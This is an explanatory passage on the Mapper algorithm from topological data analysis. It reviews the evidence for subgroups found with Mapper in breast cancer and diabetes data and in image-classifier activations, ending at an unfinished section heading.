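# Mapper graphs for finding anomalous subpopulations in neural network activations

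## How a cloud of data points becomes a graph

Mapper summarises a large set of data points as a small graph, a set of dots (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. Singh, Memoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced it in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* for data with far too many dimensions to plot. It belongs to topological data analysis, a branch of applied mathematics that studies the shape of data, such as how many separate pieces a data set has, or whether it branches or closes into a ring. Much of Mapper's early use was in biology and medicine, and Carrière and Oudot (2015), in *Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper*, count identifying a new breast cancer subgroup among its successes. More recently, researchers have applied it to the numbers computed inside neural networks.

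### Activations as points in space

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of learned weights W, adds a learned list of numbers b, and applies a fixed non-linear function σ to each result, giving σ(Wx + b). The list a layer produces for an input is that input's activation vector at that layer. Language models produce one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and many image models produce one for every patch of the image.

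A list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 768 numbers, a common width for smaller language models, is a point in a 768-dimensional space. In both spaces, the distance between two points equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Recording one layer's activations for 10,000 inputs gives a cloud of 10,000 points. If two points lie close together, the layer responds to those two inputs in nearly the same way. Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025), in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, treats every layer of a perceptron as a function that maps the whole cloud from one space into the next.

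People usually judge a model by a single average score, which doesn't show how its errors are distributed. Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test images right. The 50 errors might be scattered thinly over images of every kind. Or the classifier might get all 30 images from one scanner wrong and nearly 98% of the others right. The score is 95% in both cases. Anyone who already suspects the scanner can compute a separate score for its images. When nobody has thought of the group, a map of the cloud might help find it, provided that the group's inputs also lie near one another in activation space, which they may not.

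Such a group is an anomalous subpopulation, a small number of points that resemble one another and differ from the rest. An outlier is a single point far from everything else. One strange point may be a corrupted file, but thirty strange points that look alike probably have a common cause and will turn up again. Finding such groups also requires different tools from finding outliers. A simple outlier test measures how far each point lies from its nearest neighbour, so it misses the members of a tight group, which lie close to one another.

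### The construction

Carlsson (2009), in *Topology and Data*, sets out Mapper in five steps.

1. Choose a lens, a function f that gives every data point a number. It could be one of the coordinates, an estimate of how crowded the point's surroundings are, or the point's average distance from all the others.
2. Choose a cover: a row of overlapping intervals that together contain all the lens values.
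3. For each interval, collect the data points whose lens value falls inside it. Each collection is a slice of the data.
4. Cluster each slice separately, using the distances between the points in the original space. Carlsson's main example is single linkage, which puts two points in the same cluster if one can travel between them in hops of length ε or less, stopping only at data points in the slice.
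5. Draw one node for each cluster, and an edge between two nodes whenever their clusters have at least one data point in common.

The lens reduces each point to one number, so two points can have the same lens value while lying far apart. The fourth step separates such points by clustering each slice using the full distances. *Topological structure of complex predictions* (2022) says to run the clustering on each slice "as if it was the entire dataset". Any clustering algorithm can be used, as Singh and his co-authors stressed from the start.

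Mapper draws an edge between two clusters when they share data points. Clusters can share points because the intervals overlap. A point whose lens value lies in two intervals belongs to two slices, and so normally to two clusters. Without overlap, the graph would have no edges. An analyst can also use two lenses at once, in which case overlapping boxes replace the intervals and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

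### Thirteen points by hand

Suppose a dataset has ten points in a row at (0,0), (1,0) and so on up to (9,0), and an anomalous subpopulation of three points above them at (6,5), (7,5) and (8,5). The nearest-neighbour test for outliers cannot pick out the three, because all thirteen points have their nearest neighbour at distance 1.

Suppose the lens is the first coordinate and the intervals are [0, 4], [3, 7] and [6, 10]. Each interval has length 4 and overlaps the next by 1, or 25%. The clustering links any two points within 1.5 of each other.

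| Interval | Points in the slice | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | (0,0) to (4,0) | A: all five points |
| 3 to 7 | (3,0) to (7,0), and (6,5), (7,5) | B: the five on the long row; D: the two above |
| 6 to 10 | (6,0) to (9,0), and (6,5), (7,5), (8,5) | C: the four on the long row; E: the three above |

The long row and the short one lie 5 apart, so a hop of 1.5 cannot connect them, and the second and third slices each split in two. That gives five nodes, A to E. Three pairs of nodes share points, and an edge joins each pair: A and B share (3,0) and (4,0), B and C share (6,0) and (7,0), and D and E share (6,5) and (7,5). The finished graph has two separate components, the path A–B–C and the pair D–E, which holds exactly the three unusual points.

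Nodes B and E have overlapping intervals but no edge between them, because each point in the overlap belongs to only one of the two clusters. *Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm* (2026) explains that overlapping intervals allow an edge but don't force one, and uses a noisy circle covered by three intervals to show why the clustering step matters. Clustering splits the middle slice into an upper and a lower arc, so the graph forms a loop. Without clustering, the three slices become three nodes in a line. The thirteen points would also become a path of three nodes without clustering, with the small group absorbed into it.

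If we delete (6,5) and (8,5), only (7,5) remains above the row. It lies in both the second and third intervals and forms its own cluster in each, so the graph still has a path of three nodes and a separate pair. A single outlier can therefore produce the same graph as a subpopulation, so one has to count the distinct data points in a component, not just its nodes. This example also doesn't need Mapper, because single linkage on all thirteen original points, with the same distance of 1.5, finds the two groups. Slicing becomes useful when the small group is attached to the rest.

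### The nerve

Topologists have a name for the object that the last step builds. Let the sets $U_i$, one for each index $i$, together cover a space $X$. The nerve of this cover has one vertex for each set, and the vertices $i_0, \ldots, i_k$ span a simplex exactly when

$$U_{i_0} \cap U_{i_1} \cap \cdots \cap U_{i_k} \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, when the corresponding sets all have a point in common. A simplex is a building block: an edge for two vertices, a filled triangle for three, a solid tetrahedron for four. A Mapper graph is the nerve of the clusters with everything above the edges left out. With one lens there may be nothing to leave out. Chazal and Michel (2017), in *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, point out that if the overlap is below 50%, no lens value lies in more than two intervals, so three clusters from different intervals can never share a point.

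Nerves are useful because of a theorem called the nerve lemma. It applies when the sets of the cover are open and each set, and every non-empty intersection of several of them, is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a single point without leaving itself. A solid ball is contractible, but a ring or a pair of separate blobs is not. Under these conditions, the nerve and the space are homotopy equivalent, which loosely means that one can turn into the other by stretching, squashing and thickening, without tearing or gluing. In particular, they have the same number of pieces, loops and enclosed cavities.

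A circle shows why the condition is needed. If three arcs cover the circle, each overlapping the next a little, every overlap is a short contractible arc. The nerve is an empty triangle, which has one loop, as the circle does. If only two arcs cover the circle, they must overlap at both ends, so their intersection is two separate pieces and the condition fails. The nerve is then a single edge, which has no loop.

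Little of this guarantee carries over to Mapper. A finite set of data points has no connected pieces larger than a single point, so Mapper uses clusters instead. How well the clusters match the connected pieces of the underlying shape depends on the sampling and the clustering distance. Even with perfect data, the condition can fail. For example, if we slice a hollow tube across its length, every slice is a ring. Each ring becomes one node and the nodes form a path, so the graph doesn't show that the tube was hollow.

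### The Reeb graph

Mapper approximates the Reeb graph, which depends on the lens as well as on the space. Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, treat two points as equivalent if they have the same lens value and lie in the same connected piece of the set of all points with that value. Shrinking each class of equivalent points to one point gives the Reeb graph.

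If a ring doughnut stands on its edge and the lens is height, a horizontal cut through its surface gives one closed curve near the bottom, two level with the hole (one on each side), and one again near the top. Shrinking each curve to a point and connecting the points in order of height gives the Reeb graph, which is a short stem, a loop and another short stem. The doughnut's surface has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, but the Reeb graph keeps only the first. For the hollow tube sliced across its length, the Reeb graph is a plain line, so Mapper's path approximates it correctly.

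Mapper replaces single heights with intervals and connected pieces with clusters. Carlsson describes the Reeb graph as the limit when the intervals and their overlaps shrink towards zero. Carrière and Oudot call Mapper a "pixelized" Reeb graph. They prove that, for a continuous space, the branches and holes in the Mapper graph correspond to a subset of those in the Reeb graph, and that the subset depends on where the intervals lie. This matters when searching for small groups, because a coarse cover can lose a short branch.

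With a finite sample, very fine covers can cause the opposite error by filling the graph with loops that the underlying space does not have (Sen, Singh and Tiwari, 2026, *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*). But Carrière, Michel and Oudot prove that, with suitable intervals and linking distance, Mapper is an optimal statistical estimator of the Reeb graph. Their proof assumes that the data come from a smooth, bounded shape and that the lens varies on it in a well-behaved way. Either assumption may not hold for the activations of a large network.

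### Components, flares and loops

A separate component, like D–E above, is a set of data that no chain of shared points connects to the rest. In activation data, it may be a class of input that the layer separates well from the others. Paluzo-Hidalgo builds nerves from a layer's outputs and relates their disconnected components to linear separability, which means that a flat boundary can be placed between two classes. But a component may also be a lone outlier, a batch of near-duplicate inputs, or the result of a linking distance too short for a thinly sampled region.

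A flare is a branch that leads away from the main body of the graph and ends. Flares suit groups that shade gradually into the ordinary data. Plain clustering has trouble with these groups because a linking distance long enough to hold the main body together may also absorb the small group. Carlsson's example is a diabetes study of 145 patients with six measurements each. The lens estimated density, which is high where patients resemble many others and low where they do not. The graph had a dense core of normal or near-normal patients and two low-density flares, one for each form of the disease. A low-density slice excludes the core, so nothing links the two kinds of patient and they form separate clusters. The branches meet towards the core. The same core and flares appeared at both resolutions Carlsson shows, which counts in their favour, but the graph was only recovering forms of diabetes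 already known to medicine.

Loops are harder to interpret. A loop may reflect a property that returns to its starting value, such as the angle of an object in an image, or two different routes between the same extremes. Carlsson reports a loop in simulated data on RNA hairpins, short stretches of RNA that fold back on themselves. He writes that one might have dismissed a small feature of the graph as an artefact from the graph alone, but the underlying data showed that its nodes held distinct arrangements of the molecule. He also notes that the data did not record the order in which the molecule passes through its states, so the loop alone is not evidence of two folding pathways.

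These features depend on both the data and the lens. A ring of points gives a loop when the lens is the horizontal coordinate. If the lens is instead the distance from the centre, every point has nearly the same lens value, so the whole ring can end up in a single node. Carrière, Michel and Oudot describe flares and loops as outlining "potentially remarkable subpopulations", and add that Mapper is not robust to outliers.

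### How the graph differs from a scatter plot

The more familiar way to look at high-dimensional data is to reduce it to two dimensions and plot every point. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions along which the data vary most and discarding the others, which can hide a small group. In the thirteen-point example, the first principal component runs at about 27 degrees to the long row and accounts for about 73% of the variance. When the points are projected onto it, the three unusual ones land among the last points of the long row and just beyond them. No gap between neighbouring points is wider than 0.9, so the small group looks like part of a single line. Keeping both components would have kept the group separate, but this example has only two dimensions, and an activation vector has hundreds. Mapper still separates the small group when the first component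 is the lens, because it clusters the points in the original plane, where the two rows are 5 apart.

Two newer methods, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), move the points around on the page until close neighbours in the original space are, as far as possible, close neighbours in the picture. They show tight groups well but distort larger-scale structure. The gap between two groups on the page is a poor guide to their real distance, and a continuous cloud can appear as separate groups.

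The drawing software sets the positions of the nodes in a Mapper graph, so only the membership of the nodes and the edges between them carry information. A data point appears once in a scatter plot but may belong to several nodes of the graph. An edge between two nodes means that they share data points, which anyone can check by listing those points. The graph does not show how far apart two components are, and it depends heavily on its settings. Chazal and Michel warn that small changes in the intervals can cause very large changes in the output.

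Mapper and projection methods can agree. Carlsson applied Mapper to scanned handwritten copies of the digit 2, and the main change along the graph was a growing loop in the digit's lower left corner, in line with what the projection method Isomap had found on the same images. The two approaches also combine well, since a coordinate from PCA or UMAP can serve as the lens. In *Extracting insights from the shape of complex data using topology*, Lum, Singh and colleagues (2013) present Mapper as such a hybrid of PCA and cluster analysis, and report that it often finds subgroups that traditional methods miss. Two of Mapper's three inventors co-wrote the paper, so the claim needs independent support.

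## Subgroups found in scientific data and how well they held up

Much of Mapper's reputation for finding groups that other methods miss comes from one breast cancer study. In *Topology based data analysis identifies a subgroup of breast cancers*, Nicolau, Levine and Carlsson (2011) reported a small group of patients who had all survived and whose tumours had not spread. Other teams have since applied Mapper to more breast tumours and to diabetes, which provides some evidence on whether groups found this way recur in other patients.

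### A group with no deaths

The data covered about 300 Dutch patients, according to Science News' *Turning numbers into shapes offers potential medical benefits*. Such data record the activity of roughly 20,000 genes in each tumour sample, so each tumour is a point in about 20,000 dimensions.

Some of the variation among these points has nothing to do with cancer, because healthy tissue also differs from one person to the next. Nicolau and colleagues tried to remove that part first. Their transformation splits a tumour's vector $T$ in two:

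$$T = N(T) + D(T).$$

The normal component $N(T)$ is the part of the profile that a model of healthy breast tissue can reproduce, and the disease component $D(T)$ is the rest. If a gene has activity 9 in the tumour and 4 in the normal component, its disease component is 5. The team applied the same procedure to each healthy sample, using a model built from the other healthy samples. They then kept only the 262 genes that deviated significantly from the healthy state.

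Lang Fuentes, in *About the Mapper algorithm and its most famous application*, gives the lens as

$$f_{p,k}(V) = \Big(\sum_i |g_i|^p\Big)^{k/p},$$

where the $g_i$ are one tumour's disease components for the retained genes. The lens measures how far the tumour is from normal. With p = 1 it adds up all the deviations, so many small ones can count as much as a few large ones. As p grows, the largest deviations dominate.

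Changing the power k keeps the tumours in the same order and changes only their spacing. For example, raising lengths between 1 and 2 to the fourth power spreads them from 1 to 16. If we divide that range into four equal intervals, ignoring overlap, the lowest interval covers original lengths from 1 to 1.48 and the highest covers 1.87 to 2. A large k therefore divides the most abnormal tumours into narrower ranges of length.

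The team computed the lens, which measures the size of a tumour's deviation, for all 50 combinations of whole numbers p from 1 to 5 and k from 1 to 10. The graph they showed uses p = 2 and k = 4, the fourth power of the ordinary Euclidean length. For clustering they used correlation distance, which compares the pattern of deviation in two tumours. It is small when the same genes are high and the same genes are low in both, regardless of how large the deviations are.

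The resulting graph looked like a Y, with near-normal tissue at the bottom. One arm held tumours without the oestrogen receptor, a protein that lets oestrogen speed up a tumour's growth, and most of those patients had poor prognoses. The other arm held tumours with the receptor (ER+). That arm included a dense group of tumours with sparse data on either side. The team named the group c-MYB+ after a gene that was highly active in it. Genes of the innate inflammatory response were less active in the group than in normal tissue. The group contained 8% of the patients, about 24 people, and none of them had died of their cancer in ten years of follow-up.

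Average-linkage clustering on the same transformed data scattered the c-MYB+ tumours among several clusters. This method repeatedly merges whichever two clusters in the whole dataset have members that are closest on average, so it can group a tumour partway along an arm with samples much nearer to normal tissue. Mapper compares that tumour only with others in the same slice, which deviate from normal by a similar amount. The comparison between the methods may also have slightly favoured Mapper. If the clustering also used correlation distance, it did not use the size of the deviation, which Mapper got from its lens.

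The genes, lens and distance used to build the graph depended only on gene activity and on which samples were healthy, and the team looked up survival afterwards. The c-MYB+ patients' survival could therefore have turned out to be ordinary, whereas slicing the patients by survival would have guaranteed a difference. The group's distinct gene signature is weaker evidence, because groups formed from gene activity will differ in gene activity almost by construction.

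The 50 lens settings make the survival result harder to judge. Choosing one of the 50 graphs because a branch had good survival would bias that result, but choosing it for its clear shape would not, provided that nobody looked at survival first. Lang Fuentes notes that the paper leaves many of its choices unexplained, so a reader can't tell how many graphs and branches the team examined before choosing this one.

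If patients with a good prognosis have a 90% chance of surviving for ten years, a random set of 24 of them would contain no deaths about 8% of the time. Checking one such set in each of 50 unrelated graphs would therefore turn up about four sets with no deaths, on average. The real graphs were closely related, since k only changes the spacing, and the number of distinct lenses is closer to five. Even with five unrelated graphs, the chance of finding at least one set with no deaths would be about one in three.

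Lum and colleagues later tested whether chance could explain a high-survival flare. They repeatedly labelled random patients as the survivors, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 draws produced a concentration of survivors as high as the real one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the comparison is with patients in general. But most of the c-MYB+ patients already had good prognoses, according to Science News, so it would be fairer to compare them with other patients who had good prognoses. And although none of the 24 patients died, the true ten-year death rate could be as high as about 12% (at 95% confidence), so these patients probably do very well, but the data don't establish 100% survival.

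### Looking for the same patients elsewhere

Nicolau and colleagues repeated the analysis on two more sets of patients, totaling 134 women, and Science News reports the same result. This is the best evidence that the group is real, because there is no particular reason why settings that happened to suit the Dutch data would also work on other women. The numbers are small, though. If the group again made up 8% of patients, it held about eleven women, and under the 90% assumption there is about a 31% chance that all eleven would survive anyway. The same team also ran the analysis each time.

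Thorner, Parker and colleagues (2010) had already found independently, in *Potential Tumor Suppressor Role for the c-Myb Oncogene in Luminal Breast Cancer*, that high c-Myb activity is associated with ER+ tumours and a good prognosis. But they put the share of breast cancers with high c-Myb activity at 60–80%, so c-MYB alone can't define a group that contains only 8% of patients. Part of the group's good survival may reflect an association that holds for ER+ tumours in general.

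Other methods also produce small groups without deaths. *A computational method for clinically relevant cancer stratification* divided 1,012 breast cancer patients into four subtypes, and all 31 patients in the smallest one survived the study period of about 4,000 days. This doesn't show that they are the c-MYB+ group, because a small group with few expected deaths will sometimes have none.

The largest follow-up is *Robust and interpretable PAM50 reclassification exhibits survival advantage* (Mathews, Nadeem and colleagues, 2019), which Levine also co-wrote. The team built a Mapper graph from 1,904 tumours in METABRIC, a public collection, using the genes of PAM50, a standard 50-gene panel that sorts breast tumours into five subtypes. Their lens was the average activity of five genes typical of luminal cells, which lie towards the inside of the breast ducts, minus the average activity of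 eight genes typical of basal cells, which lie near the membrane around the ducts. The lens again did not use survival data.

They used the nodes to identify which sets of genes were high and which were low, and turned each pattern into a scoring rule. The rule averages the genes in each set, adds the averages of the sets that are high in the pattern, and subtracts the averages of those that are low. They assigned each tumour to the pattern with the highest score. This also works on tumours that were never in the graph, which makes it useful for testing a Mapper group. After some merging and splitting by hand, they had seven classes.

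They compared survival in METABRIC and in 1,082 tumours from a second collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The class with the best survival was Myo/Luminal, which combines luminal genes with genes of myoepithelial cells, another cell type of the breast ducts. Its patients survived longer than those in Normal-like, the PAM50 subtype it most resembles. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if survival were the same in both groups, was 0.003 in METABRIC and 0.023 in TCGA. These values are approximate because the test assumes two separate sets of patients, but the class and the subtype share some patients.

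The second collection gives this result stronger support than the c-MYB+ one had, but the result doesn't replicate the c-MYB+ group. Five-year survival was 89.6% in the best class and 93% in its best subclass, compared with 100% in the earlier group. These figures count deaths from any cause, so they aren't strictly comparable with the absence of cancer deaths in the Dutch group. The best single marker for the class was also a different gene, TP63. Mathews and colleagues used different genes and a different lens, which may be why the c-MYB+ patients didn't form a separate class.

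Their classes are also not sharply separate kinds of tumour. Silhouette width ranges from −1 to 1 and approaches 1 when the members of a group are close together and far from other groups. It was 0.151 for the Luminal class and 0.042 for Myo/Luminal, both higher than for the corresponding PAM50 subtypes.

### When the outcome goes into the graph

Lum and colleagues had taken a different approach to 272 tumours, using two lenses at once: the distance from each tumour to the one farthest from it, and whether the patient had survived. *The topology of data* (Loughrey, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2021), a review of topological methods in cancer research, lists this among the studies that build clinical information into the lens. Survivors and non-survivors never share a slice, so they always form separate components. A component's good survival therefore can't count as a discovery, because survival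 was used to build the graph.

The survivors formed a Y in the Mapper graph, and one arm consisted entirely of patients whose tumours had low activity of the oestrogen receptor gene, which usually means a poor prognosis. A second dataset, which recorded relapse instead of death, produced a similar arm. In both datasets, genes for chemokines, which are signalling molecules of the immune system, were more active in these patients than in the low-receptor patients who had died or relapsed.

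This link between immune activity and survival fits other evidence. Safonov (2017) cites several studies in which early-stage patients whose tumours contained more immune cells survived longer. Mathews and colleagues found that patients with basal tumours who were still alive after four years went on to do well if their tumours expressed markers of B cells, a type of immune cell, and poorly if they did not. They chose the markers by comparing short-term and long-term survivors gene by gene, so that analysis also used survival data. Researchers already knew before 2013 that some patients with low receptor activity survive, so Mapper added detail to a known group.

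The circularity is harder to excuse in *Topological Data Analysis Reveals a Subgroup of Luminal B Breast Cancer*, by Rostami, Fooshee and colleagues, again including Carlsson. They applied a Mapper-like method to 1,224 tumours from TCGA. When the lens was each tumour's average distance from all the others, the graph mixed two common subtypes, luminal A and luminal B. They then added the activity of ERBB2 as a second lens. ERBB2 is the gene for HER2, a protein that several breast cancer drugs target. With both lenses, the luminal B tumours with high HER2 formed their own branch, while those with low HER2 stayed with luminal A.

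Rostami and colleagues used ERBB2 activity as the lens, which puts tumours with different HER2 levels into different slices, so a split by HER2 level was close to guaranteed. They had also picked out ERBB2 by colouring a graph of genes according to the patients with the highest HER2 scores. The analysis therefore used prior information about HER2, although they write that the method found this subclass "without any a priori information". The distinction may well matter for treatment, but they explain that researchers had already proposed it because new drugs also work on HER2-low tumours. The study contains no survival test and no second set of patients.

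### A survival gradient that age and stage explained

*Topology-Informed Survival Analysis of Breast Cancer Patients Using the Mapper Algorithm*, which Kibisi, Abawonse and Woukeng published in July 2026, rebuilt the tumour network of Rostami and colleagues. Basal-like tumours again formed a separate branch, luminal A tumours formed a dense hub, and HER2-enriched tumours lay in between. Other people can therefore repeat the computation, but the tumours came from the same database as before, and the team does not list the split within luminal B among the three patterns it recovered.

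The team's new question was whether a patient's position in the graph predicts survival. For each node, they computed a hazard ratio, which compares its members' death rate with everyone else's. They took the node with the highest ratio, 2.94, as a landmark and divided the patients into thirds by their distance from it. Patients closer to the landmark had worse survival (p = 0.0228).

The effect disappeared after adjusting for age and cancer stage. Before the adjustment, each step away from the landmark was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.90, or about 10% lower risk. Afterwards the ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no effect. Patients at the landmark typically had later-stage cancers and were 71.3 years old on average, compared with 54.4 for those farthest away. The graph had mostly found older patients with more advanced disease, whom doctors could have identified from the records.

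Another of the paper's results is circular. Kibisi and colleagues labelled Basal-like patients "discordant" if they outlived the median luminal A patient, and luminal A patients "discordant" if they died sooner than the median Basal-like patient. They then tested whether the label predicts survival and got a hazard ratio of 65.91 among the luminal A patients. Because they assigned the label using survival times, it was almost certain to predict survival. A more interesting result is that discordant Basal-like tumours had high activity in genes from the luminal A region of the gene network, and vice versa, but this needs checking in other patients.

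The most convincing part of the paper is a test on held-out patients. The team built a graph from 80% of the patients and used their survival to mark each node as high, middle or low risk. They then gave each remaining patient the risk level of the node with the most similar average gene profile, or used a weighted vote among nodes if no match was close enough. Survival among the held-out patients followed the order of the three risk levels, and the differences persisted after adjustment for age, stage and treatment. Using survival to mark the nodes doesn't undermine this test, because the held-out patients' survival had no influence on the marks.

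All of these patients came from a single cohort, and the team calls for tests on external data. The team also did not compare the graph with a simpler predictor built from the same genes, so it isn't clear how much the graph contributed. This gap is common, and Loughrey and colleagues found no comprehensive comparison of topological methods with existing alternatives. They add that it is hard to know in advance which settings will reveal important structure.

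### Subtypes of type 2 diabetes

Li and colleagues (2015) applied Mapper to type 2 diabetes. *Topological data analysis in biomedicine* describes their data as a combination of genetic information and clinical variables from electronic health records. They found three subgroups in the graph. The first was marked by kidney disease and damage to the retina, both well-known complications of diabetes, the second by cancer and cardiovascular disease, and the third by cardiovascular and neurological diseases, allergies and HIV.

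A genetic analysis then found markers specific to each subgroup, and the functions of the genes involved matched the subgroup's illnesses. Most Mapper studies offer less supporting evidence. But a search through so many genetic markers will nearly always find some that differ between groups, and a gene's known functions are often broad enough to fit more than one disease. Repeating the analysis in other patients would be a stricter test. The third subgroup's mixture of illnesses also doesn't suggest a single cause, and it may partly reflect who uses the hospital.

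Later classifications of diabetes have found different groups. In the best known, Ahlqvist and colleagues used k-means clustering, which assigns each patient to the nearest of k centres. *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* reports that they began with 8,980 newly diagnosed patients in Sweden and measured six variables, including age at diagnosis, body mass index and insulin resistance. They found five groups, including an autoimmune form of the disease. *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes* calls the approach robust and reproducible in different populations.

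Groups can be reproducible even if they are not well separated. In *Etiologies underlying subtypes of long-standing type 2 diabetes*, four of the five clusters among 348 Emirati patients matched groups from the Swedish study. But 57% of the patients fell where clusters overlapped, and the average silhouette score was negative for four of the five clusters.

*Associations of diabetes subgroups and lifestyle with incident dementia* used another method on 2,292 patients and found three subgroups, as Li and colleagues did, but the groups were different. One had high body weight and inflammation, another had late onset, high blood pressure and weak kidney function, and the third had early onset with high blood sugar and cholesterol.

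None of these classifications recovers Li's subgroups. The studies used very different variables, as *A novel diabetes typology* points out for the field as a whole, so this isn't a failed replication. Still, Li's result lacks the kind of support that the Swedish groups have. One likely reason is that another clinic can assign its own patients to the Swedish groups using six standard measurements, whereas matching the records of a whole hospital system is much harder.

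### What a study of activations can have

The more credible results above come from studies that kept the outcome, or at least the test patients' outcomes, out of the construction. In a study of activations, the natural outcome is whether the model's answer was right. A researcher can build the graph from activations alone and look up the errors afterwards, as Nicolau and colleagues did with survival. Using the error itself as a lens is fine for exploration, but a high error rate in a node then proves nothing until the same group also has a high error rate on new inputs. A lens made from the model's confidence is a borderline case, because confidence is usually correlated with error.

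Independent data are much easier to get for a network than for a disease. Nicolau and colleagues had about 24 patients in their group and couldn't generate more, but a researcher can often run thousands of new inputs through a model in minutes. The researcher needs a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns new inputs to the group, like the scoring rule of Mathews and colleagues. New inputs from the same source provide a test like the 80/20 split of Kibisi and colleagues, while inputs from a different source provide a harder one, closer to the move from METABRIC to TCGA. Testing a second network takes more care because its activation vectors have different coordinates, so the researcher has to check whether the same inputs group together again.

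Network research has its biggest advantage in checking the mechanism. Thorner and colleagues could silence c-Myb in cultured cells, but nobody can do that to a patient and compare the outcomes. In a network, researchers can change the suspected cause and run the model again. For example, if a group of misclassified X-rays all carry the mark of one scanner, researchers can erase the mark and count how many errors disappear.

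They should also check for the equivalents of age and stage, which for text include the length, language and source of the input, before concluding that the graph has revealed something new. If a group's high error rate disappears when we compare it with other inputs of the same length, the group is just a set of long inputs that we could have found by sorting by length.

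## What the graphs have shown inside image and language networks

Researchers first applied Mapper to the weights of neural networks, the numbers that training adjusts, and soon afterwards to activations. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) describes graphs that Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson published in 2019 of the small filters that image networks learn. In nearly every layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, the main shape was a circle, which Carlsson had earlier found in small patches of natural photographs. The two then constrained networks' weights to shapes of this kind, which improved performance on new images. Most of the activation studies that followed did not change the network.

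### Legs and faces in an image classifier

*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) presents a tool for browsing Mapper graphs of activations. The team mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that won the 2014 ImageNet competition. They ran 300,000 ImageNet images through it, 300 from each of 1,000 classes. The network produces an activation vector for each patch in a grid, which is 14 by 14 at layer 4c. The team kept the vector from one patch per image, chosen at random away from the edges, so each layer gave 300,000 points. These points had 256 dimensions at the earliest layer they used and 1,024 at the last.

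Each vector describes one patch of a photograph but carries the class label of the whole photograph. A vector labelled "rugby ball" may come from a player's leg or the grass, so the labels are a rough guide to what a node contains.

The lens was the L2 norm (Euclidean length) of the vector, which measures how strongly the layer responds to the patch. The cover had 70 equal intervals that overlapped by 20, 30 or 50%.

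The team clustered the points with DBSCAN, which finds regions where points are dense. A point is a core point if at least five points lie within a radius ε of it. DBSCAN joins core points that lie within ε of each other, adds any other points within ε of a core point, and discards the rest as noise.

The team set the radius in two ways. One was to use 1,000 everywhere. The other was to sort the points of each layer by the distance to their fifth-nearest neighbour, plot the distances, and take the value at the "elbow", where the curve bends sharply. The second method gave these radii:

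| Layer | 3a | 3b | 4a | 4b | 4c | 4d | 4e | 5a | 5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius ε | 830 | 1,070 | 1,750 | 1,630 | 1,330 | 980 | 775 | 790 | 260 |

The fixed radius of 1,000 is nearly four times the elbow value at layer 5b, so it will tend to merge clusters there. At layer 4a it is little more than half the elbow value, so it will tend to split clusters or turn their members into noise. The team used three overlaps and two kinds of radius, which gave six graphs for each of nine layers, or 54 in all.

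Their best-known example comes from layer 4c, with 30% overlap and the elbow radius. Two branches lead away from a node of 381 vectors. The node's three most common classes, rugby ball, Indian elephant and wig, seem to have nothing in common. To see what the vectors might represent, the team used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image of random noise until it produces similar activations. The images for one branch looked like animal legs, and its main classes were breeds of dog and horses. The images for the other branch looked like distorted human faces. Its class names had little to do with faces, but the photographs in its main classes contained people, often in close-up. Rugby players and elephants have both legs and faces, which may be why they appear in the node where the branches meet.

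ImageNet has no labels for legs or faces, so this branch shows more than the classes the network learned to predict. But the names come from people looking at blurry synthetic images, which the team warns can be hard to interpret. The fork is also a tiny part of the layer. The norms have a bell-shaped distribution, so equal intervals put most of the vectors into a few slices, where some nodes hold thousands of them. Rathore and colleagues say that the branches and loops in their examples come from the smaller nodes.

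### Checking the fork with other projections

When Rathore and colleagues highlighted the points of the leg–face fork in t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same layer, the points were scattered across the plots. The team presents this as an advantage of Mapper, but it could also mean that the nodes group dissimilar activations. t-SNE mostly keeps close neighbours together, so points scattered across its plot may not have been close neighbours in the activation space. A node can contain such points because DBSCAN links points in chains, so two members of one cluster can lie many radii apart.

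PCA on all 300,000 points showed no fork either. The team then drew the smallest box around the fork's points, found about 86,000 neighbouring vectors, and ran PCA on those alone. In this plot, the fork's points formed clusters separate from their neighbours. Rathore and colleagues concluded that the fork "is not spurious".

The PCA check shows that the clusters aren't just an effect of how the software drew the graph. PCA projects points at right angles onto a plane, which can bring two points closer together but can't move them further apart. Any gap in the plot must therefore exist in the full space too.

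Mapper had picked these points because they had similar norms and lay in the same dense regions, and points selected for being close together will often look close together in a plot. To find out whether the fork is special, one could highlight some unremarkable chains of nodes from the same graph in the same way and see whether they stand out just as well. The check also reused the vectors that had produced the fork, so it doesn't show whether the fork would reappear with different photographs or with different patches of the same photographs. The comparison with t-SNE was uneven, because t-SNE was run on the whole layer while PCA succeeded only on a part of it chosen with Mapper's help. Running t-SNE on the same 86,000 points would have been fairer.

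PCA also doesn't show whether the network uses the difference between the two branches. One test would be to subtract the average "leg" vector from the average "face" vector, remove the resulting direction from the activations, and see which predictions change. The team did not run this test.

The paper also shows a node of 398 vectors at layer 5a that splits into a branch of bird faces and a branch of mammal faces. At layer 4d, six nodes form a loop that the team interprets as the fur, nose, ears and eyes of dogs and foxes. The loop is less convincing, because there is no obvious reason for a series of body parts to lead back to where it started. The paper illustrates each of these structures with a single parameter setting. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that users "may simply tune the parameters until they see what they want to see".

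### Class separation from layer to layer

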